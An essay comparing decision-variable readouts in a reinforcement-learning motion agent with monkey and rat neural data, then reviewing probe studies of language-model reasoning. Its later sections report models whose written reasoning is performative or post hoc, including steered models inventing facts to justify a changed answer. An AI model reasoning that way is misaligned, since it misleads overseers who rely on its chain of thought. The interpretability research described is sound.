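The network has no internal noise, so every swing in the agent's decision variable (DV) comes from the frames. Across all of Peixoto and colleagues' monkey trials, the motion on the screen explained a large share of the variation in the DV, because strong rightward motion usually sends the DV to the right. But among trials with the same coherence and direction, the motion explained very little of the variation, and it did not account for the changes of mind.

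An agent and a monkey could therefore change their minds equally often for quite different reasons. In their abstract, Wispinski and colleagues list "flexibly changing their mind in the face of new information" among the abilities that the networks learned. Taken literally, that phrase describes the agents better than it describes Peixoto and colleagues' monkeys.

Internal noise could be treated as a detail of implementation, because a claim that the agents add up evidence to a threshold can be true without it. But standard accumulation models include noise in the equation for the running total, so a change caused by noise and one caused by evidence are different events in the algorithm too. Treating noise as a detail of implementation is therefore only partly justified.

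Even within one animal, the apparent source of the noise can depend on the data. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* (2024) analysed rats that heard clicks from the left and the right and had to turn towards the side with more clicks. Its model describes how the accumulated evidence a changes in each short interval dt:

da = λa dt + (right clicks − left clicks) + accumulator noise + click noise

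Here λ controls whether old evidence fades or grows, and is unrelated to the penalty above. When the team fitted the model to the rats' choices alone, most of the noise seemed to come from the clicks. When they included the neural recordings in the fit, they found much more noise in the accumulator and its starting value. They suggest that the accumulator noise of a single area averages out across the brain. An agent whose only noise comes from the stimulus might therefore match the rats' behaviour better than it matches the activity of any recorded area.

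Letting the agent draw its actions at random, as it did in training, would change when it answers and sometimes which answer it gives, but it would not change the DV before it answers. As long as the agent waits, the LSTM layer receives the same inputs as before. Noise in the LSTM units would make the DV fluctuate, but Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that the results would probably depend heavily on how the investigator added it. Adding the noise during training seems better, because the network would then have to learn to make decisions despite it.

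An investigator could also use the noiseless agent to test how well the monkey analysis works, by predicting the agent's DV from motion energy among trials with the same coherence and direction. The frames determine all of the variation in the agent's DV, so a perfect measure of the relevant motion would explain 100% of it. If motion energy explained only 20%, the other 80% would come from features of the dots that this measure misses, or from the way the network combines them. Motion energy could then leave out the same kinds of variation in monkeys, and a weak relation with it would be poorer evidence that their changes of mind originate inside the brain.

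### A probe fitted at the last moment

Wispinski and colleagues used a single probe, fitted at the answer step, for the whole trial. Peixoto and colleagues used different decoders for different parts of the trial and tested each one outside its own period. The decoders for the dots and for the period around the "go" cue were almost interchangeable, but the decoder fitted during the reach did poorly in the earlier periods.

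That decoder is the closest one in the monkeys to the agent's probe, but the comparison is loose because an agent's simulated eye movement takes a single step and involves no muscles. The dots decoder is a better example to follow. During the dots, one set of weights worked about as well as separate weights for every 50 milliseconds, but during the reach, separate weights worked better because the activity associated with each choice was changing quickly.

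At the answer step, the agent both chooses a side and stops waiting, and the probe may detect both events. Suppose that some units become active whenever the agent stops waiting, whichever side it chooses, and that the probe gives them a small weight because this cancels a fluctuation in other units. If these units contribute −2.2 to the DV at the answer step, the regression will add about 2.2 to its constant to compensate. When the dots appear, the units are inactive but the constant remains, so the DV starts at about 2.2. This is one possible explanation for the offset in the agent's DV.

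The direction that represents a preference can also rotate during a trial. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, analysed recordings from two monkeys that judged either the motion or the colour of moving dots. Activity related to the choice first grew along one direction. It began to rotate into others 300 to 350 milliseconds after the dots appeared, at about the time the choice became predictable with more than 95% accuracy. Information about the motion also rotated into other directions and persisted there, although an earlier analysis along a single direction had suggested that it faded.

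A probe with fixed weights can mistake such a rotation for a change of mind. Suppose that an agent favours "right" with a constant strength of 10, while the direction that carries this preference turns towards the one it will have at the answer step. The probe picks up 10 times the cosine of the angle between the two:

| Angle to the direction at the answer | 120° | 90° | 60° | 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
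| True preference for "right" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decoded DV | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The decision variable (DV) goes from left to right although the preference never changes. If every trial rotated this way, the average traces would start on the wrong side, which would be easy to spot. A rotation of less than 90° would be harder to notice because it would only make early preferences look weak.

Aoi and colleagues also found that the first direction alone predicted the monkeys' choices nearly as well as the full model throughout the stimulus. The later rotation therefore added to the code without replacing it, which makes it less of a concern. They used pseudotrials, which combine the activity of neurons from different trials, so their analysis does not show how the direction turned during any one decision.

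*Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* (2022) found a simpler dependence on time. In its version of the click task, the side with more clicks switched at random about once a second, and the rat had to report the side that was correct at the end. The team recorded from the frontal orienting fields (FOF), a cortical area that helps prepare head and body turns. Of 579 active neurons, 103 distinguished left from right before the movement. For these, a single curve relating firing rate to accumulated evidence, multiplied by a gain that varied with time, captured an average of 90% of the variation in the firing-rate maps. The gain rose for about half a second, until the earliest the rat might have to respond, and then stayed level.

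In a network with this kind of code, a probe fitted to activity late in the trial would get the sign of the DV right at every step. But if the early gain were half the final gain, the same evidence would produce a DV half as large early in the trial, and a rule with a fixed threshold would miss early preferences. Rescaling the DV separately at each step would fix this, but if the code rotated, the probe would need new weights.

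Fitting a probe at each step and testing it at all the others shows which problem an agent has, and is easy to do in a network. If a probe fitted ten steps before the answer still works twenty steps before it, the same weights can be used across that range. If it doesn't, a change of mind should count only if it appears both with the fixed weights and with weights fitted to that part of the trial, because changing the weights can by itself flip the decision variable.

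Even with a suitable probe, the monkeys' DV and the agent's differ in timing. Peixoto and colleagues estimated that motion took 170 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 180 in the other. A monkey's DV therefore reflects dots shown that much earlier, while a new frame reaches the agent's LSTM layer on the same step. Each reading of a monkey's DV also came from spikes counted over 50 milliseconds, which is nine steps for an agent running at 180 Hz. The agent's rule requires a preference to last only four steps, less than half that time. Averaging the agent's DV over nine steps would make the two more alike.

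Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge the missing delays and suggest adding them in future work. A simple way would be to show a 60 Hz agent each frame about ten steps late. Their general reply works well here, because a delay changes only the timing of an algorithm's steps. The exception is an overt change of mind after the dots have vanished, which in people may depend on evidence that is still being processed.

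### Layers and brain areas

Wispinski and colleagues call the convolutional and LSTM units "rough analogues" of areas MT and LIP. Any running total in the agent has to pass through the LSTM layer. Monkeys don't depend on LIP in this way, since they can recover from its inactivation within a session. Finding a running total in the LSTM layer therefore shows that the agent keeps one, but not that the layer's role is similar to LIP's.

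The figures also plot the agent's DVs next to monkey DVs from Peixoto and colleagues, who recorded in premotor and motor cortex. By the team's own analogy, the LSTM layer should instead be compared with LIP, where Steinemann and colleagues have recorded populations large enough to follow single decisions. Alternatively, the team could probe a later layer of the agent, closer to its actions.

The number of apparent changes of mind can depend heavily on which brain area is recorded. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* compared the FOF with the posterior parietal cortex, a rough counterpart of the region that contains LIP, and with the anterior-dorsal striatum, which lies below the cortex. Apparent changes were rarest in the FOF and most frequent in the striatum. The rats' apparent changes tended to occur shortly before the clicks ended,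 whereas monkeys' changes became rarer as the trial went on.

Each area also weighed evidence in its own way. In the striatum and parietal cortex, λ was negative, so clicks lost influence over time. In the FOF, λ was positive, so early clicks gained influence over time, and the bound was low. The FOF therefore seemed to commit early and ignore later clicks.

Other differences between the recordings may have contributed to this result. Each area's data came from different rats, and one rat supplied 38 of the 48 striatal neurons. The experimenters never recorded more than five neurons at once, and in many sessions only one, so the estimates relied heavily on the model. Once the modelled evidence reaches the bound it stays there, so a low bound leaves little room for a change of mind. However, when the team fitted the model to choices alone, λ did not differ significantly between the groups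 of rats, which makes it less likely that the rats simply had different strategies.

*Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* reports frequent changes in the FOF, the only area recorded. "Stable" in the title means that neurons kept the same relation to the evidence before and after a change. The task forced changes by switching the correct side, whereas in the three-area study the correct side stayed the same and most changes had no obvious cause in the clicks. Both results are compatible with an FOF that follows clear reversals in the evidence but seldom reverses without them. A count of changes therefore depends on the task as well as on the area.

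An agent can be compared with an animal at the level of the algorithm even though it has no striatum, but the result depends on whether the standard is the algorithm of the whole animal or that of one brain area. Suppose that one area gives three successive clicks the weights 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, while another gives them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. An animal that averaged the two would give the clicks nearly equal weights of 0.75, 0.7 and 0.75, although neither area does. If brains work like this, an agent that matches the whole animal need not match any one area, and an agent that matches one area may decide quite differently from the animal.

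Units in the same layer of a network can accumulate evidence differently. In the striatum, a model in which each neuron followed its own noisy accumulator predicted the data better than one with a shared accumulator. LSTM units may likewise keep several running totals that decay at different rates, and a probe would merge these into one decision variable.

An LSTM unit's output can also change when its cell state does not. Suppose a unit stores a steady total of 2 in favour of "right", and a probe on its output, h, gives DV = 10h − 3. With the output gate at 0.9, h is 0.9 × tanh(2) = 0.87 and the DV is 5.7. If the gate falls to 0.1, h drops to 0.10 and the DV to −2.0. This change of sign looks like a change of mind, although the stored total is still 2.

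This is another reason to fit separate probes to the outputs and the cell states. A reversal that appears only in the cell states is a change in the agent's memory that has not yet affected its behaviour.

### Too many units and too many choices

An investigator can record all 128 LSTM units of an agent on every trial, which removes many of the problems of recording with electrodes. In the rats, each additional neuron recorded narrowed the estimate of the accumulated evidence. Both rat studies also selected neurons that distinguished left from right, which is unnecessary when every unit can be recorded.

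With 128 units, though, a probe can find patterns that mean nothing. A linear probe with a constant has 129 adjustable numbers. Unless the activities happen to line up in some special way, it can fit any labels on up to 129 trials, and it has an even chance of perfectly fitting random labels on 258. Thousands of test trials prevent this when the probe predicts left and right, but not when it predicts something rare, such as whether a trial will contain a change of mind. With 60 such trials and 60 others, the probe would always fit perfectly, so only held-out trials could show whether it had learned anything.

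Held-out trials do not protect against flexible analysis. An investigator can choose the agent, the layer, the hidden or cell state, the step for fitting, the penalty, and how large a swing must be and how long it must last to count. Ten agents, two kinds of state, five thresholds and four durations allow 400 analyses, of which about 20 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Wispinski and colleagues' result held for most of the rules they tried, but it would be more reassuring had they fixed the agent and the rule beforehand.

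Neuroscientists have the same freedom in choosing an analysis, but adding another monkey may take them years, while training another 180 Hz agent took about 20 hours on 20 processor cores. A team could therefore settle every choice on the ten existing agents and then run the analysis once on ten new ones. This applies to comparisons of both algorithms and implementations, since a false positive is equally misleading about either.

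### Using networks to test the methods

Lindsay proposes using trained networks to test neuroscience's standard analyses. Neuroscientists rarely check whether these analyses lead to a correct understanding of a neural system rather than an appealing story about it. Trained networks are suited to this because an investigator can observe every unit and test any explanation by changing the network. They also resemble brains more closely than the simulated microprocessor that an earlier study used for the same purpose.

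The proposal ranks the results of an analysis on four levels. At the lowest level, the results can't be interpreted. At the second, they give an intuition too vague to act on. At the third, they suggest a specific experiment, and at the highest, that experiment confirms the prediction. Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. If an analysis separates activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise, removing the noise-related activity should improve recognition.

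On this scale, the motion agent's DV has reached only the third level, because Wispinski and colleagues did not push the activity along the probe's direction. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes reached the highest level for some layers, where adding the probe's vectors steered the agent as predicted. Although they set out to study planning rather than to test neuroscience, their work follows the procedure Lindsay describes. Later work found that the network's own channels steered the agent's movements better than probes did, so a probe can steer an agent as predicted and still be less effective than another method.

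Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. When researchers test a method on artificial data, knowing the answer can guide them to it, and they may test only for mechanisms they already had in mind. The motion study loses some of this advantage because it judged the agents by four properties of primates. If an agent had solved the task in an unfamiliar way, those criteria would have shown that it was not primate-like, but not how it solved the task.

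In several studies that Lindsay reviews, the selectivity of single units, a popular measure, was a poor guide to their importance for a network's performance, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. We can therefore infer little about how much the motion agents' LSTM units contribute to the answer from the finding that 72.9% of them responded to coherence.

Under Lindsay's condition, a method's failure in a network counts against its use in brains only if the network satisfies the method's assumptions. Logistic regression needs some overlap between left and right answers to produce meaningful odds. The agent may not provide that overlap, so its inflated DV is no reason to distrust the monkeys' calibrated one. However, investigators who keep the weights fixed assume in both agents and monkeys that a preference keeps the same direction throughout a trial. If this assumption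 often failed in agents, monkey researchers would have reason to check it more carefully.

The motion agents could also show how many neurons a decoder needs to detect changes of mind. An investigator would give the probe five randomly chosen LSTM units, about as many neurons as the best rat sessions provided, then 20, then all 128, and add noise to imitate spikes. At every apparent change, the investigator would make a copy of the agent answer immediately. If the probe on five units often indicated a change when the copy's answer stayed the same, and the probe on 128 units rarely did, many of the changes decoded from small recordings might be errors too.

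## Do such readouts work in language models trained by reinforcement learning?

The motion agent's policy output contains a preference between left and right at every step, even while the agent waits. A language model, by contrast, produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its policy output is a list of probabilities for the next token. When the model has just written "the second clue rules out", those probabilities concern the name that comes next, not the answer it will give two pages later. An investigator who wants to follow the answer through the reasoning therefore needs a probe more than one studying the motion agent does.

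Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Each token is an action, and the main reward typically comes only after the last one.

Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input for the next step, so a probe can score well by detecting information already in the text. And because the model normally samples its tokens at random, two runs from the same question can reach different answers, which limits how well any probe could predict the answer before the reasoning starts.

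The choice may be an answer to a question, an action such as calling a search engine or another tool, or a decision to do nothing.

### The answer or the next word?

Suppose a model is working out which of five people has a key. It will eventually answer "Mara", but its next words are "Tom can't have it". Just before it writes "Tom", its activity must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe for the final answer might then output "Tom", and a graph of the probe's outputs would seem to show the model's answer changing from Tom to Mara.

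Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by fitting two probes of the same kind to the same activity, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. They used synthetic logic puzzles in which every candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random position, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote out their reasoning as ordinary text, with thinking mode off. The paper does not report whether either model was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result concerns written reasoning in general.

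The probes read the activity at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. The analysis included only puzzles that the model went on to solve.

| | Next name: accuracy | Next name: guessing | Final answer: accuracy | Final answer: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

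With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the correct answer would predict the next name 1/(K − 1) of the time. The team used this stricter baseline for the next-name probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-name probe scored 96.6% against a baseline of 23.4%, and the final-answer probe scored 22.1% against 18.6%. The gap between the two probes, each measured from its own baseline, is about 70 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and about 58 for Llama.

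The final answer did become readable when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the readout's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

Low accuracy can also mean that a probe is too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activity and refitted the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the signal at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that, compared with 22.1% without it. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly faint signal of this form, but the model could represent its answer in another form.

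In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with thinking mode on, and a more powerful probe could use all the text so far. This time the order was reversed, with the probe beating its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by only 23 for the next option named. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one less than 12%, so it was not simply finding the right answer. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments. The team tried to vary the model and task separately, but some of the probes failed to learn, and the team does not claim to know what reversed the order.

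The team's attempt at a causal intervention also failed its check. Pushing the activity towards a different candidate as the model writes its answer should change the answer, but it did so in none of 400 cases. Han and colleagues therefore call the intervention uninterpretable and draw no causal conclusion from it. In a later exploratory test, they replaced the model's whole state before one name with its state before another. The next name switched in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, against 0.3% with no swap. They had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none, which weakens the apparent separation between the next name and the final answer. They also point out that a state taken from just before a name is almost certain to make the model write that name.

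### Speaking up or staying silent

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a synthetic group conversation and at each point outputs one token to speak or another to stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of points. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can decide immediately or reason first.

Training some versions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, brought no clear improvement in the decisions. GRPO samples several attempts at the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If all the attempts make the same mistake, they get the same reward and the algorithm learns nothing from them.

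The text of a conversation can make the model's decision predictable before the model has made it, for instance when someone has just stated a wrong date. Mendi and Bent therefore compared their probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier given the words of the prompt but not the model's activity. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
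|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.63 |
| Activity before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| Activity 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activity at the end of the reasoning | 0.98 |

These figures come from Qwen3-8B before the GRPO training. The team probed the GRPO versions only before and after the reasoning, and found the same pattern at those points.

The flat stretch is unlikely to be due to an insensitive probe. The same kind of probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt in a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to decide immediately, so it can detect an early decision.

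By the time of the jump at the end, the model has probably written its conclusion and is about to output the decision, so the probe may simply be detecting that text or the imminent token, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles. The text-only baseline does not rule this out, because it was given the prompt but not the reasoning. A classifier given the text of the reasoning so far would be a fairer comparison at that point.

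The early reasoning also influences the decision before a probe can detect the decision in it. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 28% of decisions, whereas replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%, so the first half had already moved decisions towards their final values. The probe at the halfway point nevertheless did no better than the text-only baseline. The filler result also suggests that early-stop tests in language models call for caution. Without its usual reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks at almost every opportunity, so an interruption can change the decision simply by disturbing the format.

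### How a mixed test set creates early decoding

Mendi and Bent got a flat curve only after they removed a source of false early decoding. The items where speaking is right came from scenarios written to contain an error or a gap, while many of those where silence is right came from ordinary chatter. A probe can do well on this mixture by distinguishing the scenarios from the chatter.

Suppose the model speaks on 80 of 100 scenario items and 10 of 100 chatter items. A probe that detects only the kind of item could predict "speak" for every scenario item and "not speak" for every chatter item. It would be right on 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 items, or 85%, before the model has reasoned at all, but it couldn't distinguish between items of the same kind. Mendi and Bent therefore tested the probe within families of similar items, and the probe's early advantage over the text mostly disappeared.

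A probe trained on three-line contexts also performed near chance on full conversations. When the team trained new probes on full conversations, it found that a modest signal was present before the reasoning, beyond what the text explained. The finding that the decision comes late is therefore partly due to the short contexts.

### Answers that can be read early

Other studies could read models' answers from their activity before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Developers often train such models partly by reinforcement learning on ratings of their answers, but not by the kind used to train models to reason at length.

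The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The team took the model's average activity at the last token before the reasoning on questions it went on to answer "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and used the difference as a probe. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where most of the models needed written reasoning to do well.

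Cox and colleagues then added this direction to the activity at every token the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding orthogonal vectors of the same length. Some models wrote made-up facts that supported the new answer, and one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The team kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from biasing the last few words.

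An answer that could be read out was not always final. When the team replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a version containing a planted mistake, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases. The study also has no text-only baseline, and the words alone can reveal much about the answer, as in a sentence that puts an iPhone on Iwo Jima during the war.

In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and even there, steering the model's activity rarely changed its answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write.

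Yet larger models trained by reinforcement learning can have readable answers from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions. They trained an attention probe to predict the final answer from a weighted average of activity at earlier tokens, with the weights learned by the probe. They also ran a version of the early-stop test, cutting the reasoning off at each step and making the model answer immediately. As a third measure, they had another language model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it pointed to an answer.

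On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started with low accuracy and improved gradually, at nearly the same rate in DeepSeek-R1.

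The reader was told not to solve the question and to abstain if the text gave no clear sign. Without these instructions, it would probably have done much better on MMLU-Redux, because a capable reader can work out the correct answer, and DeepSeek-R1 usually gives that answer. The forced answers are better evidence, since they show what the model would have answered if stopped. The probe on DeepSeek-R1 was also well calibrated. Stopping the model as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. This readout has therefore passed both an early-stop test and a calibration test.

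Linear probes can also decode a model's decision to call a tool, in some cases before its first token of reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for reasoning models, which developers usually train by reinforcement learning. Shifting the models' activity along the probe's direction changed their behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

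*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines how eight instruction-tuned models choose among tools. Steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of held-out tool pairs. The next-word problem also applies here, because steering might only raise the score of the tool's name. The paper compared its steering direction layer by layer with one built from the output weights for the tool names, and concluded that the models make part of the choice before the output layer.

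### When the model writes "wait"

A chain of thought often contains visible revisions, the closest thing in text to an overt change of mind. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a revision only if the text contains both an explicit sign of reconsideration and a real change of plan, such as rejecting an earlier hypothesis. The second condition excludes cases where a model writes "wait" and carries on as before.

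Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark the revisions and compared them with the attention probe's output. The probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses. Written revisions were about twice as common in the other responses (0.045 per step) as in these (0.020 per step). They write in the abstract that revisions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's output, but these rates don't support so strong a claim.

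In one response, the model had to work out the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about a difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

Across many responses, the timing was inconsistent. The team defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer between two steps, and looked for revisions within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this was not the case on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS 120B, revisions seemed to come before the shifts. These patterns changed substantially with other windows and thresholds, much as the results from Kiani and colleagues' monkeys changed with the choice of window.

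The imminent-word problem could affect these shifts as well. If the model is about to write "but maybe it's C", the probe may move towards C because of the upcoming letter rather than a change in preference. Forcing the model to answer at the same step would help to distinguish the two, since the forced answer should also become C if the preference has changed.

Probes can also detect whether an answer is correct, rather than which answer the model prefers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) decoded whether a reasoning model's intermediate answer was correct, even before the model had fully written it. Using this signal to decide when to stop reasoning cut token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. On their own, the models often kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer, so they apparently didn't use this information even though it could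 be decoded, as with the second foraging variable in the mouse cortex.

### Which disagreements come from the method?

A few comparisons changed one main thing and kept the rest roughly the same:

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | Probe reads one token, or all the text so far | 32% average accuracy, or 88% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, attention probe | Easier or harder questions | Answer readable early, or only gradually |
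| Cox and colleagues | Tasks, probe | Instruction-tuned models, or GPT-OSS 20B | Usually readable before reasoning, or less so |
| Mendi and Bent | Qwen3-8B, type of probe | Fine-tuned to decide at once, or reasoning first | AUROC before reasoning of 0.997, or 0.66 |
| Mendi and Bent | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | Before or after GRPO | No visible difference |

The disagreement in the first row comes from a difference in method. Someone who tried only the single-token probe would have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 has no early answer. Cox and colleagues did succeed with a single token, but they always read the same one, and their probe predicted a meaning such as "implausible". Boppana and colleagues used one probe for every position, and it had to predict an option letter, which means something different in each question.

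Differences in method may also explain why some probes transfer and others don't. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), which studies language models in general rather than those trained by reinforcement learning, reports a tool-call direction that works across tools, domains and forms of request. The study isolated the decision to call a tool by comparing carefully matched requests. Mendi and Bent trained their probe on a single format, so it may have relied on features specific to that format.

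Other disagreements involve differences in both method and model. Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the early readout of answers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text, without reinforcement learning of its own. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the final letter 29% of the time, barely above the 27% from always choosing the most common letter. But the probe could use only the last 64 tokens. The model's small size probably also lowered the probe's accuracy, because Boppana and colleagues found that answers were less readable early on in the smaller distilled models than in DeepSeek-R1.

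The third and fourth rows are the best evidence that models really differ, because the type of probe was the same. In the fourth, fine-tuning and the way of answering changed together, but both kinds of decision came from the same original network. The second row shows that the question also matters. A model can have its answer ready for a fact it remembers but still need to work through a hard problem, so even a single model may not always decide at the same point.

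None of this evidence isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS 20B differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in size, design and training data as well as in how it learned to reason. Among these studies, only Mendi and Bent made a direct comparison before and after training. Their training hardly improved the decisions, so it is unsurprising that the probes found the same pattern afterwards.
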